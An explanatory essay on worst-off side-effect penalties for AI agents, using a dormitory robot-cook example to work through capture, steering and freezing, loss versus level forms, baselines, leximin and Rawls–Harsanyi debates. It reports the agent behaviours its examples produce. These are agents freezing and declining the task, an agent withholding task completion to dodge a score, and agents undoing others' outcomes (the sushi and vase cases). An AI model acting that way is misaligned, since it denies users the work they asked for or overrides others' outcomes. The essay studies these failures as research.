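# How one fragile or strategic bystander can control an AI agent's worst-off side-effect penalty

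## What a worst-off side-effect penalty is

A side-effect penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward when the agent does harm that its task did not call for. In the worst-off version, the amount depends only on the bystander who fares worst. A bystander is anyone the agent affects but does not work for. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, give the example of a robot cook in a shared dormitory kitchen. The robot is told only to make dinner, but other students need the kitchen afterwards, and some of them have severe allergies. A considerate robot would also clean up, leave some milk and keep allergens away from other people's food.

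Suppose the designer ties the penalty to the worst-off student. This strongly protects a student with a dangerous peanut allergy, as intended. But the penalty may then be captured, meaning that this one bystander's values alone determine it, whatever happens to everyone else in the building. Capture can lead to freezing, where doing nothing becomes the agent's best choice, or to steering, where the agent switches to a different action. A student with no allergy may also have a reason to claim one.

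No known planning study directly tests how a fragile or strategic bystander affects a worst-off penalty. Most of the evidence comes from related fields and may not transfer well to planning, though the formulas are exact.

### The agent's reward and other people's value

The robot in the example learns by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can. A state is a full description of the situation, such as what is in the fridge and what is on the counter. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The value function of a policy, written V, gives the total reward someone can expect from following the policy from a given state onward, with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards.

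Suppose a student loses one point for each step of work, and making dinner takes her eight steps. If we ignore the discount, the kitchen is worth −8 to her. If the robot leaves the salt on a shelf she needs a stool to reach, dinner takes ten steps and the kitchen is worth −10.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the general form of a side-effect penalty like this:

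task reward − β · d(current state; baseline)

The baseline is the state the world is compared with, d measures how far the world has moved from it, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Two of their examples show how large β should be. An agent that crosses a room by the shortest path will break a vase, which a small detour would avoid. An agent that makes an omelette has to break eggs. With a well-chosen β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but not the whole reward for the omelette. The method is still in use. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalized language-model agents for favors that harmed an absent team. This cut the rate of harm among its trap favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favors.

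Krakovna's d tracked what the agent itself could still do. A tall robot would therefore pay nothing for leaving the salt on the top shelf. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, put other people's value functions there instead. Their agent's reward is

- during the task: α₁·r₁
- on the step that ends the task: α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·F(s′)

where r₁ is the agent's own reward, s′ is the state it leaves behind, and F scores how good that state is for the others. The two α's are "caring coefficients". With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the robot ignores everyone else; with α₁ = 0 it ignores its own task. (In one of their gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares, a high enough coefficient led the agent to pay 50 points to fence off a neighbor's flowers.)

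The robot receives F only at the end because in this model the others use the kitchen after the robot has finished. A robot that expects a bad score can therefore avoid it by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy finishes if there is no discounting, every step gives the robot a negative reward, and at least one policy always finishes.

The score for others can take several forms. P(V) is the probability that the robot gives to a possible value function V.

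- Expected return: Σ P(V)·V(s′), the average over all the value functions.
- Worst case: min V(s′), over every V with a probability above zero.
- Worst-off agent: min over i of αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ)·Vᵢⱼ(s′), which takes the place of α₂·F. For each person i it averages over what that person might value, and then it takes the lowest result.

The worst-case score is the lowest value any agent might get, while the worst-off score is the lowest average value among the agents. The difference matters for capture. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 1% chance that one student has a severe allergy. A dirty kitchen is worth −100 to her if she has the allergy and 10 if she doesn't, so 8.9 on average. It is worth 5 to a second student for certain. The worst-case score is −100, because of the first student's unlikely allergy, and the worst-off score is 5, from the second student. To capture the worst-off version,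 a bystander has to look badly off on average rather than merely have a chance of being badly off.

The caring coefficients multiply each person's value before the minimum is taken, so giving someone a higher coefficient can remove her influence on the score. Suppose two people have values of 10 and 4, and both have coefficients of 1. The person at 4 sets the score. If her coefficient is tripled out of concern for her, her entry becomes 12, so the other person sets the score and her value no longer affects it. When values are negative, as when every step loses a point, a higher coefficient instead lowers her entry and makes her more likely to set the score. The examples below use equal coefficients, which avoid this problem.

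Of the three *Be Considerate* papers, only the 2021 preprint gives the worst-off formula in symbols. According to its conclusion, the work did not explore fairness criteria "in great measure". So the worst-off penalty has a precise definition but has been studied very little.

### Level form, loss form and the baseline

The worst-off formula above is a level form: it looks at how well off the worst-off person ends up. A robot with this reward gains by helping her as well as losing by hurting her. A designer who only wants the robot to do no damage may prefer to count losses alone. For that purpose Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, the peer-reviewed version, include a score that penalizes only negative change:

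Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀))

Here s₀ is the initial state, before the robot does anything. The lower of the two values equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)), and V(s₀) is already settled when the robot starts, so the formula amounts to subtracting expected losses and ignoring gains. Krakovna and colleagues call the same operation a truncated difference. Both groups then add up or average the losses. Taking the largest loss instead gives the loss form of the worst-off penalty, which neither group writes out. With b for the baseline, the two forms are:

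- Level form: task reward + β · min over i of Vᵢ(s′)
- Loss form: task reward − β · max over i of max(0, Vᵢ(b) − Vᵢ(s′))

The level form and the loss form can pick out different people. Suppose one student is miserable for reasons unrelated to cooking and stays at 2 whatever the robot does, while the robot lowers another student from 9 to 3. In the level form, the minimum is 2 before and after, so the robot gets no penalty for the damage. In the loss form, the drop of 6 sets the entire penalty. Someone who is always badly off can therefore control the level form without losing anything, whereas controlling the loss form requires losing more than anyone else.

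The loss form also depends on the baseline, and every available choice has a known fault. The initial state is the simplest baseline, but *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out that it can penalize the agent for changes the agent did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish would irreversibly change the initial state, so an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

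An inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. This solves the sushi problem but creates a new one. An agent that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A stepwise baseline compares the present with what would have happened without the agent's latest action. This removes the reason to put the vase back but can miss delayed harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, where the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The paper recommends running the baseline from the start of the task after all.

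*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures a bystander's loss against a reference policy for the assistant, which is a random policy in the experiments. In the kitchen, the designer therefore partly decides who counts as having lost something by choosing the baseline. If the counter is already covered in peanut dust in the baseline, the allergic student loses nothing when the robot adds more.

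### Sum, maximin and leximin

A worst-off penalty applies maximin, the rule of choosing whatever makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. (Game theorists also use "maximin" for something different, the payoff that a player can guarantee against any opponent.) The main alternative is to maximize the sum of everyone's utility. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the standard definitions of utilitarian welfare as the sum of individual utilities and egalitarian welfare as their minimum. The two often agree, as in that paper's two-player example, where mutual cooperation is best by both.

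Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If two options leave the worst-off person equally well off, leximin compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. The table gives invented values for three students and three ways for the robot to make dinner.

| What the robot does | Ana | Ben | Chloe (allergic) | Sum | Lowest | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks fast, leaves peanut traces | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 2, 9, 9 |
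| Disinfects, finishes Ben's milk | 8 | 5 | 4 | 17 | 4 | 4, 5, 8 |
| Disinfects, takes some milk from Ana and Ben | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4, 6, 6 |

With a sum, the robot leaves the peanut traces, because Ana and Ben gain more than Chloe loses. With maximin, it disinfects and is indifferent about the milk. With leximin, it also disinfects, but it prefers that Ana and Ben share the burden of the milk, because the second-lowest value is then 6, compared with 5 when Ben bears it alone. Ben's interests count only because Chloe's value is exactly 4 in both rows. Exact ties are rare when values are finely measured, so switching from maximin to leximin would leave Chloe with nearly all of her control over the robot.

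The first row shows why a designer might distrust sums. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) gives a starker example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Most people think one premature death is worse than any number of moderate headaches, but if a headache counts for anything, enough headaches add up to more than a death. If a headache scores 1 point and a death scores a million, 1,000,001 headaches outweigh the death. In the loss form of the worst-off penalty, the headaches still score 1 however many people have them.

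Not every objection to adding up calls for maximin, though. *Quantifying Harm* discusses a hospital that could kill a healthy passer-by, Billy, and save five patients with his organs. Adding up utilities favors killing him, but adding up *harms* does not if the baseline is everyone's current state of health, since killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. Choosing that baseline answers the objection without giving up the sum. For cases like the headaches, the same paper keeps the sum and adds an extra penalty whenever some identifiable group, possibly a single person, suffers much more than average. Alamdari and colleagues mention another intermediate option, the generalized Gini rule, which counts everyone but gives more weight to people who are worse off.

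Maximin is the extreme choice. It gives all the weight to whoever is worst off, regardless of how she got there, so it would let a million people lose 9 points each to spare one person a loss of 10.

### Four bystanders who can end up at the bottom

The expected-return, worst-case and worst-off scores all start from a distribution over other people's value functions, which Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has. They list possible sources (watching the environment, simulation, crowdsourcing) but say they have not addressed how to obtain a realistic distribution. In the 2022 version, they warn that a wrong one may lead the agent to do actual harm, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. For example, one student might score a noisy evening at −5 while her neighbor, who is no more bothered by it, scores it at −500. An average would dilute the −500 somewhat,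 but a minimum would carry it into the penalty undiluted.

So a very low value can reach the robot for several reasons, and they call for different responses.

Chloe is fragile because of an allergy she did not choose, and the harm to her is real. In a kitchen test in the 2022 paper, the robot took two extra steps to disinfect for an allergic successor, but it used the expected-return formula rather than the worst-off one.

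Another student has an expensive taste. Over the years she has taught herself to enjoy only elaborate meals that she cooks with saffron in a silent kitchen, and anything less leaves her dissatisfied. Her dissatisfaction is real too, but she helped cause it, though not with the robot in mind. Under the level form of the penalty, she may always be the worst-off person. Under the loss form, she matters only if the robot makes things worse for her than the baseline does.

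The exaggerator has a mild intolerance and reports a lethal allergy. The problem is that the robot then has the wrong value function for her. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they truly prefer by misreporting what they want. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, get this property by recording only which side each person takes on each question and discarding how strongly they feel, so exaggerating gains nothing. A worst-off penalty can't use this method as it stands, because it has to compare how badly off people are.

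In the last case, a bystander creates the vulnerability. A student who wants the robot out of the kitchen on Fridays leaves an uncovered iced cake on the counter every Friday afternoon. Steam from the robot's cooking would ruin the cake, and he really would mind. He hasn't lied, so a more accurate value function would only confirm the loss. The robot would need to know why the cake is there, but the formulas don't include that information. In the 2022 paper, the other agents follow fixed policies, whatever the robot does. Yang and colleagues make the same simplification for their bystanders and leave adaptive ones to future work.

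## The arithmetic by which one bystander decides the penalty

Suppose the dormitory robot has cooked a dinner and must wheel it to the student who ordered it, at the other end of the building. The delivery is worth 10 points. Ten other students live along the way, and the trolley rattles. Route A runs down the bedroom corridor, where nine of them lose 1 point each from the noise and the tenth, Dana, loses 8 because noise gives her migraines. Route B runs through the common room and interrupts everyone's evening. The nine lose 4 points each, and Dana, who spends less time there, loses 3.

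| What the robot does | Each of the nine loses | Dana loses | Largest loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes route A | 1 | 8 | 8 | 17 |
| Takes route B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 39 |
| Stays in the kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the designer uses the loss form with a weight of 2, the robot subtracts twice the largest loss. Route A is then worth 10 − 16 = −6 and route B is worth 10 − 8 = 2, so the robot takes B. If the designer has the robot subtract a tenth of the total loss instead, A is worth 8.3 and B is worth 6.1, so the robot takes A.

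The disagreement comes from using the maximum, not from the difference between the two weights. Going from A to B reduces Dana's loss by 5 points and increases the other nine bystanders' combined loss by 27, yet the largest loss falls from 8 to 4. Both routes earn the same 10 points, so changing the weight can never change which route is better, only whether the better route beats staying in the kitchen.

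### How fragile Dana has to be

Multiplying both of Dana's losses by a number k gives losses of 8k on route A and 3k on route B. The original example has k = 1. A higher k could mean that she is more sensitive, measures her losses in smaller units, or exaggerates, but the arithmetic is the same in each case.

| k | A, worst-off | B, worst-off | Robot's choice | A, sum | B, sum | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
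| 0.25 | 6 | 2 | A | 8.9 | 6.3 | A |
| 1 | −6 | 2 | B | 8.3 | 6.1 | A |
| 2 | −22 | −2 | stays | 7.5 | 5.8 | A |
| 6 | −86 | −26 | stays | 4.3 | 4.6 | B |
| 22 | −342 | −122 | stays | −8.5 | −0.2 | stays |

Under the worst-off rule, the robot switches from route A to route B when k passes 0.5, because Dana's loss on A then exceeds 4, the largest loss on B. Route B keeps its value of 2 until k passes 4/3, when her loss there also exceeds 4. Its value then falls, and once k passes 5/3 the robot does better by staying in the kitchen. So it takes someone just over half as sensitive as Dana to change the route, and someone less than twice as sensitive to stop the delivery.

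Under the sum, the robot switches to B only when k passes 5.4, and it freezes only when k passes about 21.

The gap between the two rules' switching points widens as the number of ordinary students grows. With N ordinary students, the total loss is N + 8k on route A and 4N + 3k on route B, so the sum switches routes at k = 3N/5. With 99 ordinary students, Dana's losses would have to be 59.4 times as large as in the original example to reach that point. Under the worst-off rule, the switching point stays at 0.5, because adding students who each lose 4 points on route B leaves the largest loss there at 4.

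The sum, however, also grows with the number of students affected. At a weight of 0.1, more than 100 ordinary students losing 1 point each would cancel the delivery, even if Dana feels nothing. A designer can avoid this by subtracting the average loss instead. For the original ten students, the average with a weight of 1 gives the same results as the sum. With N ordinary students, the switching point is still 3N/5, and the robot freezes when k passes 2N + 10/3.

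Under every version, the k needed to freeze the robot depends on the worst-off weight. If the designer halves the weight to 1, Dana needs a k above 10/3, rather than 5/3, to freeze the robot. If the designer raises it to 3, route B is worth at most 10 − 12 = −2 however Dana feels, because the effects on the other nine already outweigh its benefit. The robot then takes A until k reaches about 0.42 and stays in the kitchen at higher values. At this weight, Dana can no longer steer the robot to B, but she can stop it with a smaller k.

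### Conditions for capture, steering and freezing

For any option x, let R(x) be the task reward, L(x) Dana's loss, M(x) the largest loss among the other bystanders and T(x) their total loss. With a worst-off weight of β, the conditions are:

- Capture: L(x) > M(x). The penalty on option x is then β·L(x), and other people's losses do not affect it as long as they stay below hers.
- Steering from A to B: the robot would choose A without Dana, but R(A) − β·max(M(A), L(A)) is lower than R(B) − β·max(M(B), L(B)). If the rewards are equal, this requires L(A) to exceed both M(B) and L(B).
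- Freezing: β·max(M(x), L(x)) > R(x) for every way of doing the task, although without Dana at least one way would be worthwhile.

Capture has to be checked separately for each option. At k = 1, Dana captures the penalty on route A but not on route B, where the other nine have the largest loss and set the penalty at 8. She still determines the robot's route, because she only needs to control the penalty on the route it would otherwise take. Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, classes the egalitarian rule as a "rank dictator", meaning that the person at a fixed position in the ranking determines the result. For the egalitarian rule that is the bottom position, which different people can occupy under different options.

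On a captured route, the robot can do a lot of harm to others without raising its penalty. If the nine students on route A each lost 8 points instead of 1, the total loss would rise from 17 to 80, but the penalty would still be 16.

The steering condition also explains why having many bystanders limits one person's control under the sum but not under the maximum. Under the sum, Dana's gain from the switch from A to B has to exceed everyone else's combined loss: L(A) − L(B) > T(B) − T(A), or 5k > 27 in the example. Under the worst-off rule, her loss on A only has to exceed the largest single loss on B.

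When the robot has alternatives, it is harder for a bystander to freeze it than to change its route. Suppose the robot can also deliver by a slow back staircase, where the delivery is worth only 7, the nine lose 3 points each, and Dana hears nothing. This route is worth 7 − 6 = 1 at any k, so the robot takes the stairs once k passes 1.5, and making Dana more fragile cannot keep it in the kitchen. To freeze the robot, a bystander has to be hurt by every worthwhile way of doing the task. Someone with a very general complaint ("any noise after six") therefore has more power than someone with an equally severe but specific one.

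The published experiment closest to varying k is in the 2021 preprint by Alamdari and colleagues. Two simulated agents each have to build a box in a factory, and they share a single key. If the first agent leaves with the key, it ends with −24 points and the other agent ends with −123. If it returns the key, the scores are −25 and −33. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 point and raises the other's by 90, so the first agent returns it once its caring coefficient passes 1/90, or about 0.011. Once the coefficient passes 1, the first agent waits and lets the other use the key first. The scores become −33 and −25, so the first agent loses 8 points and the other gains 8.

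In that formula the coefficient multiplies the other agent's rewards, so doubling those rewards has the same effect as doubling the coefficient. An agent with a coefficient of 1 would start giving way to anyone whose rewards were on a slightly larger scale than its own. But this experiment has only one bystander, so a sum and a minimum give the same result, and the experiment can't show what happens with several bystanders.

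### Hidden harm in the level form

So far the robot has counted losses. The level form instead adds the welfare of whoever ends up worst off to the score, and it gives the same choices as long as everyone starts at the same level. If all ten students start at 20 and the weight is 2, route A scores 10 + 2·12 = 34, route B scores 10 + 2·16 = 42 and staying in the kitchen scores 40. The robot takes B, as before.

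Then Eli moves in. He is severely depressed, and his welfare is 5 whatever the robot does. The lowest value is now 5 under every option, so routes A and B both score 20 and staying scores 10. Suppose there is also a shortcut through the students' bedrooms that makes the delivery worth 11 and lowers each of the other ten from 20 to 6. It scores 11 + 10 = 21, so the robot takes it. The ten students lose 140 points between them and Eli gains nothing, but the robot incurs no penalty because the lowest value is still 5.

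*Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (Jacobsen and Kohli, 2026) notes the same sensitivity in aid allocation. The paper studies how an administrator can distribute aid while revealing little about any one recipient, and it scores each person's welfare from 0 to 1. Its privacy standard requires that changing one person's data barely change the result. Jacobsen and Kohli chose to maximize the sum of welfare partly because one person with welfare 0 forces the egalitarian objective to 0, regardless of everyone else's data. Among 1,000 people, one person can change the average by at most 0.001 but can change the minimum by as much as 1. The paper makes this point in passing and runs no experiment on it, but it applies to any minimum, including the one in a robot's penalty.

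Economists call a rule separable if people who are unaffected by a choice have no influence on it. Endriss shows with a three-person example that the egalitarian rule is not separable. The rule is indifferent between (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) because the lowest value is 1 in both. If the first person gets 10 more points in both cases, the rule prefers (11, 7, 8) to (11, 3, 5), even though the choice still doesn't affect that person. The sum and leximin are both separable.

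Leximin does fix the choice among routes. Eli is at 5 under all of them, so leximin compares the second-lowest values, which are 16 on route B, 12 on route A and 6 on the shortcut, and ranks B first. But staying in the kitchen ranks higher still, because the second-lowest value is then 20. To let the robot deliver dinner at all, the designer has to express the students' welfare as a single number and weigh it against the 10 points, and Endriss reports that no such number can represent leximin exactly.

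The designer can still approximate leximin by sorting everyone from worst off to best off, multiplying their values by 1, w, w² and so on, and adding the results. As w shrinks toward 0, the ranking approaches leximin, and at w = 1 it is the ranking by plain sum. With w = 0.1 and the same overall weight of 2, route B scores 23.6, route A 22.8, the shortcut 22.3 and staying 14.4. The robot takes B here, as it does under leximin.

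It barely works, because Eli still pushes everyone else down the list, and the next worst-off person counts only a tenth as much as he does. With Eli in the building, the robot takes the shortcut if the reward for it rises from 11 to above 12.2. Without him, the reward would have to exceed 32.2. If a second student is stuck at 5, a reward of about 10.2 is enough. A larger w would protect the others better, but it would also bring the penalty closer to the sum that the designer wanted to avoid.

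Leximin's need for exact ties causes trouble here too. If the robot estimates Eli's welfare at 5.001 after the shortcut and 5.000 after route B, leximin picks the shortcut. Treating nearly equal values as equal would avoid this, but *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) shows that it can go badly wrong. The paper's goal is a classifier that minimizes the error rate of the worst-served group, then that of the second worst-served group, and so on. In its example, one classifier has error rates of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three groups. Another has a rate very slightly above 0.5 for the first group, 0 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

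Exact leximin picks the first classifier. If the learner tolerates even half of that excess, it can choose between the two classifiers at random, which gives error rates of about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. An arbitrarily small tolerance can therefore raise the lowest error rate from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues give a more careful definition of approximate leximin that avoids this jump. Their work concerns error rates across groups, and nobody seems to have applied the definition to an agent's side effects, but a robot that has to estimate people's welfare would face the same difficulty.

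The loss form avoids the Eli problem because Eli loses nothing. But leximin still requires a choice between the two forms. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) considers cases in which people claim more in total than there is to share. It notes that the best division rule by leximin depends on whether you compare what people receive or what they lose. Suppose two people claim 60 and 100 from a fund of 100. Comparing what they receive gives them 50 each, while comparing their losses gives them 30 and 70, so each gets 30 less than they claimed.

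### Crowds and people the robot is unsure about

A large enough group will usually include someone as fragile as Dana. Suppose each student independently has a 1% chance of being that fragile. Among 10 students, the chance that at least one is fragile is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Among 100 students it is 63%, and among 300 it is 95%. Under the worst-off rule, one such student is enough to make the robot switch from route A to route B. Under the sum, more than three-eighths of the students would have to be fragile.

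This assumes the robot can identify who is fragile. If it has only the 1% figure, the result depends on whether it averages before or after taking the maximum.

| How the robot handles its uncertainty | Loss on A, 10 students | Loss on A, 100 students | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over each student's possible losses, then takes the largest average | 1.07 | 1.07 | A in both buildings |
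| Works out the largest loss for every possible mix of students, then averages | 1.67 | 5.44 | A with 10 students, B with 100 |
| Takes the largest loss that has any chance of happening | 8 | 8 | B in both buildings |

The top row uses the published worst-off formula. Under that formula, crowd size makes no difference, and a student who is probably ordinary barely affects the penalty. The robot takes the corridor even when there is a 63% chance that someone there will lose 8 points, which is odd for a rule meant to protect the worst-off person. With the middle row's method, the robot switches to route B once the building has 56 students.

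Under the published formula, one bystander can come to control the penalty when the robot learns more about her. When it learns that Dana is fragile, her expected loss on route A rises from 1.07 to 8. If everyone else is ordinary, even a 43% chance that she is fragile is enough to make the robot switch to route B, so a student who exaggerates only has to convince it that her fragility is about that likely.

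Large crowds also inflate the penalty when nobody is fragile. Suppose every student loses 1 point on route A, but the robot's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of 10 estimates will be about 2.5 on average, and the largest of 100 will be about 3.5. A robot that treats its estimates as the truth would subtract 7 points in the larger building instead of the correct 2. Averaging over the students would mostly cancel these errors, but taking the maximum selects the largest overestimate.

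### People who might not exist

The bottom row of the table shows the worst-case score, which Alamdari and colleagues suggest may be desirable for avoiding rare disasters. The size of the probability doesn't affect this score, so a one-in-a-billion chance of a fragile student counts exactly as much as a certainty. Adding another possible value function to the robot's list can lower the score but never raise it.

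The possible student doesn't have to correspond to a person. In this model the designer need not decide how many people there are, because the value functions on the list can belong to different people or all be guesses about one person. The list is finite, so its most extreme entry sets the penalty, and a designer who adds an entry with k = 1,000 just to be thorough freezes the robot. If the robot builds the list by crowdsourcing, one of the sources Alamdari and colleagues mention, a single strange submission could do the same.

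Their 2022 paper demonstrates on a small scale how much the choice of score matters. Six simulated agents enter a room from different places, and all want to play with the same doll. The first agent decides where to leave it for the others. Alamdari and colleagues found that with the expected-return score, the best policy leaves the doll close to most of the agents. With the worst-case score, the best policy minimizes the distance to the furthest agent, so that agent's position counts for more than the majority's convenience. All six agents are real and equally sensitive, so distance alone is enough to give one of them control.

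In the same test, the best policy under the score that penalizes negative change leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for the sixth agent. This score averages over everyone but gives no credit for gains, so the agents who would have benefited from a move could not offset that one loss. A designer who drops the maximum but still counts only losses can therefore still end up with a robot that one person can block.

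A worst-off rule can also protect someone whom an average would neglect. In another of the 2022 experiments, an agent has to leave a mailroom key somewhere, and its score depends on the share of five other agents who could then use the key. With a caring coefficient of 1, it leaves the key in a room that two of the five can enter. With a coefficient of 5, it walks further to a room that four can enter. It needs a coefficient of 25 to take the key to the common area, where the fifth agent can reach it too. Under an average, the one agent shut out of the second room counts for only a fifth of the score. A minimum would give both rooms a score of zero, creating the strong pull toward anyone excluded that a designer hopes to get from a worst-off rule.

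### The scale problem

Everything above assumes that 8 points of Dana's loss can be compared with 4 points of someone else's. That fails if people's rewards are on different scales, as Alamdari and colleagues warn. The robot can't learn the scale by watching people, because multiplying all of Dana's rewards by 100 leaves her best policy, and so her behavior, unchanged. Even if the robot could predict everything she does in the kitchen, it couldn't tell whether her k is 0.4, which gives her no influence over it, or 40, which brings it to a complete stop.

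People's scales can differ in their unit, as when one person counts in dollars and another in cents, and in their zero point. According to Endriss, moving someone's zero point doesn't change how the sum ranks options, since it adds the same amount to every option, but changing their unit can. Both changes can affect the egalitarian rule's ranking. The loss form of the penalty subtracts one of a person's values from another, so her zero point cancels out but her unit does not. The Nash product, which multiplies everyone's values together, ranks options the same way whatever the units, as long as all values are positive. But it has the weakness that Jacobsen and Kohli point out for the minimum, because one person at 0 makes the whole product 0.

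Alamdari and colleagues suggest that a designer might use the caring coefficients to put everyone on a common scale, but add that suitable values may be hard to find. This causes a problem in the worst-off formula because the coefficients sit inside the minimum. For the ten students who start at 20, without Eli, giving everyone a coefficient of 2 reproduces the earlier scores of 34 for route A, 42 for route B and 40 for staying.

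Suppose the designer worries about Dana's migraines and raises her coefficient to 4. Her entry on route A rises from 24 to 48, so the lowest entry is now 38, from the other nine, and the route scores 48. Route B still scores 42, so the robot switches to route A, the corridor. Dana then loses 8 points instead of 3 because the designer raised her coefficient. The switch happens once her coefficient passes about 2.67.

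Setting a coefficient to zero is worse. A designer might do this to keep one person from influencing the robot. But if all values are positive, that person's entry becomes 0 under every option, and 0 is always the minimum, so none of the students is protected. Routes A and B both score 10 and the bedroom shortcut scores 11, so the robot takes the shortcut.

Whether extra care helps or hurts someone under this formula depends on where the designer happened to set zero. With negative values, extra care protects a person as intended, so the problem would not show up in the published gridworlds, where agents lose a point for every step. The experiment that gave different agents different coefficients also used a sum.

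The coefficients work properly in the loss form because losses are never negative. A higher coefficient always raises a person's entry, and a coefficient of zero removes her from the calculation without affecting anyone else. Extra care still has a drawback, because the coefficient has exactly the same effect as k. If the designer doubles Dana's coefficient relative to everyone else's, the robot treats her as someone with k = 2 and stays in the kitchen.

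## Philosophical cases: fragility, expensive tastes and who should bear the cost

The arithmetic shows how much influence Dana has over the robot, but not how much she should have. If her migraines are an illness, sparing her may be worth nine interrupted evenings. If she has trained herself to hate noise, the other nine might fairly ask why their evenings should be interrupted for her sake. Philosophers have argued about people like her since the 1970s, in debates over how a society should share its resources. The conclusions drawn here about the dormitory apply their theories to a case they did not discuss.

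### Cases against maximin

The argument started with *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which the philosopher John Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, including whether they would be rich or gifted. Rawls thought they would choose by maximin, because their whole lives would be at stake and they would have no good basis for estimating their chances. For income and wealth, this gives the difference principle, under which inequalities are acceptable only if they improve the position of the least well off.

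In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, a review of Rawls's book, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1973) pointed out that under maximin any benefit to the worst-off person, however small, outweighs any loss to someone better off, unless the loss leaves that person below the worst-off person's level. Maximin therefore seems to require medical procedures that keep people barely alive, with little satisfaction, even if paying for them reduces everyone else to poverty. Suppose a patient's welfare is 1 without the treatment and 2 with it, and paying for it lowers the welfare of 999 other people from 50 to 3. Maximin favors the treatment because the lowest value rises from 1 to 2, although the others lose 46,953 points in total.

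Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) adds some smaller cases. In one, two people have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few more months from the drug. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is plainly less fortunate, while common sense gives it to the patient who would recover fully. In another, a society has some money left over after meeting everybody's material needs. It can teach higher mathematics to someone with exceptional talent and a consuming interest in the subject, or train someone with a severe learning disability, who might learn to tie his shoelaces. The difference principle favors the training, however much more the mathematician would gain.

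The antibiotic case is less damaging to the level form of the penalty than the schooling case. Harsanyi ranks the patients by their prospects before either gets the drug, but the level form depends on the state the agent leaves behind. In that state, one of the two has died of pneumonia, whoever got the drug. If death counts as 0 for both, maximin is indifferent, and leximin gives the drug to the patient who would recover fully. In the schooling case, both rules still select the training if it raises one person from 10 to 11 and the mathematics course raises the other from 60 to 90, because the lowest value is 11 with the training and 10 with the course.

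The loss form gives different answers, because these cases are about benefits and it counts only losses. In Arrow's case, if the baseline is a society without the treatment, introducing it takes 47 points from each of 999 people, while leaving things alone takes nothing from anyone, so the loss form favors leaving things alone. But if the society already provides the treatment and the designer uses that as the baseline, the patient would lose 1 point if it stopped, and nobody loses anything if it continues. The 47 points that each of the others would regain if it stopped don't count, so one barely living patient determines the penalty. Switching from levels to losses therefore keeps a society from taking on such a burden, but doesn't help it get rid of one it already has.

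Harsanyi blamed the problem on how Rawls's imagined people choose. A New Yorker who judged every option by its worst possible outcome would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home, because the plane to Chicago might crash. He proposed that people who don't know their place in society should assume an equal chance of being anyone in it. With n people, their expected utility is then (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n, so they would choose whatever gives the highest average utility.

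In the corridor, a student who might be any of the ten expects to lose 1.7 points on route A and 3.9 on route B, so she chooses A. She would choose B only if she thought her chance of being Dana was above three in eight, but it is one in ten. Harsanyi thought that choosing by maximin amounts to being nearly certain that you will be the worst-off person, and he saw no justification for that.

One individual can also dominate a rule that adds up everyone's utility. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from whatever other people give up than they lose by giving it up. A society that maximized total utility would have to give the monster everything. Maximin gives the monster nothing once it is better off than somebody else. In a side-effect penalty that adds up losses, the monster would be someone whose suffering outweighs that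 of all her neighbors combined, but to control a worst-off penalty, she would only have to be worse off than each of them.

Harsanyi went too far in concluding that maximin gives the unacceptable answer wherever it and utilitarianism clearly differ in what they recommend. In Norcross's example of one death against a million headaches, most people reject the answer reached by adding up the harms.

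### Rawls's replies

As Arrow notes, Rawls's principles apply to the choice of social institutions, not to each separate allocation, so Rawls did not intend maximin for decisions like these. In a 1974 reply that Harsanyi quotes, Rawls wrote that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle", which is not meant to tell a doctor how to treat patients. By "the worst off" he meant a representative member of a social position, such as that of unskilled workers, not the unluckiest individual.

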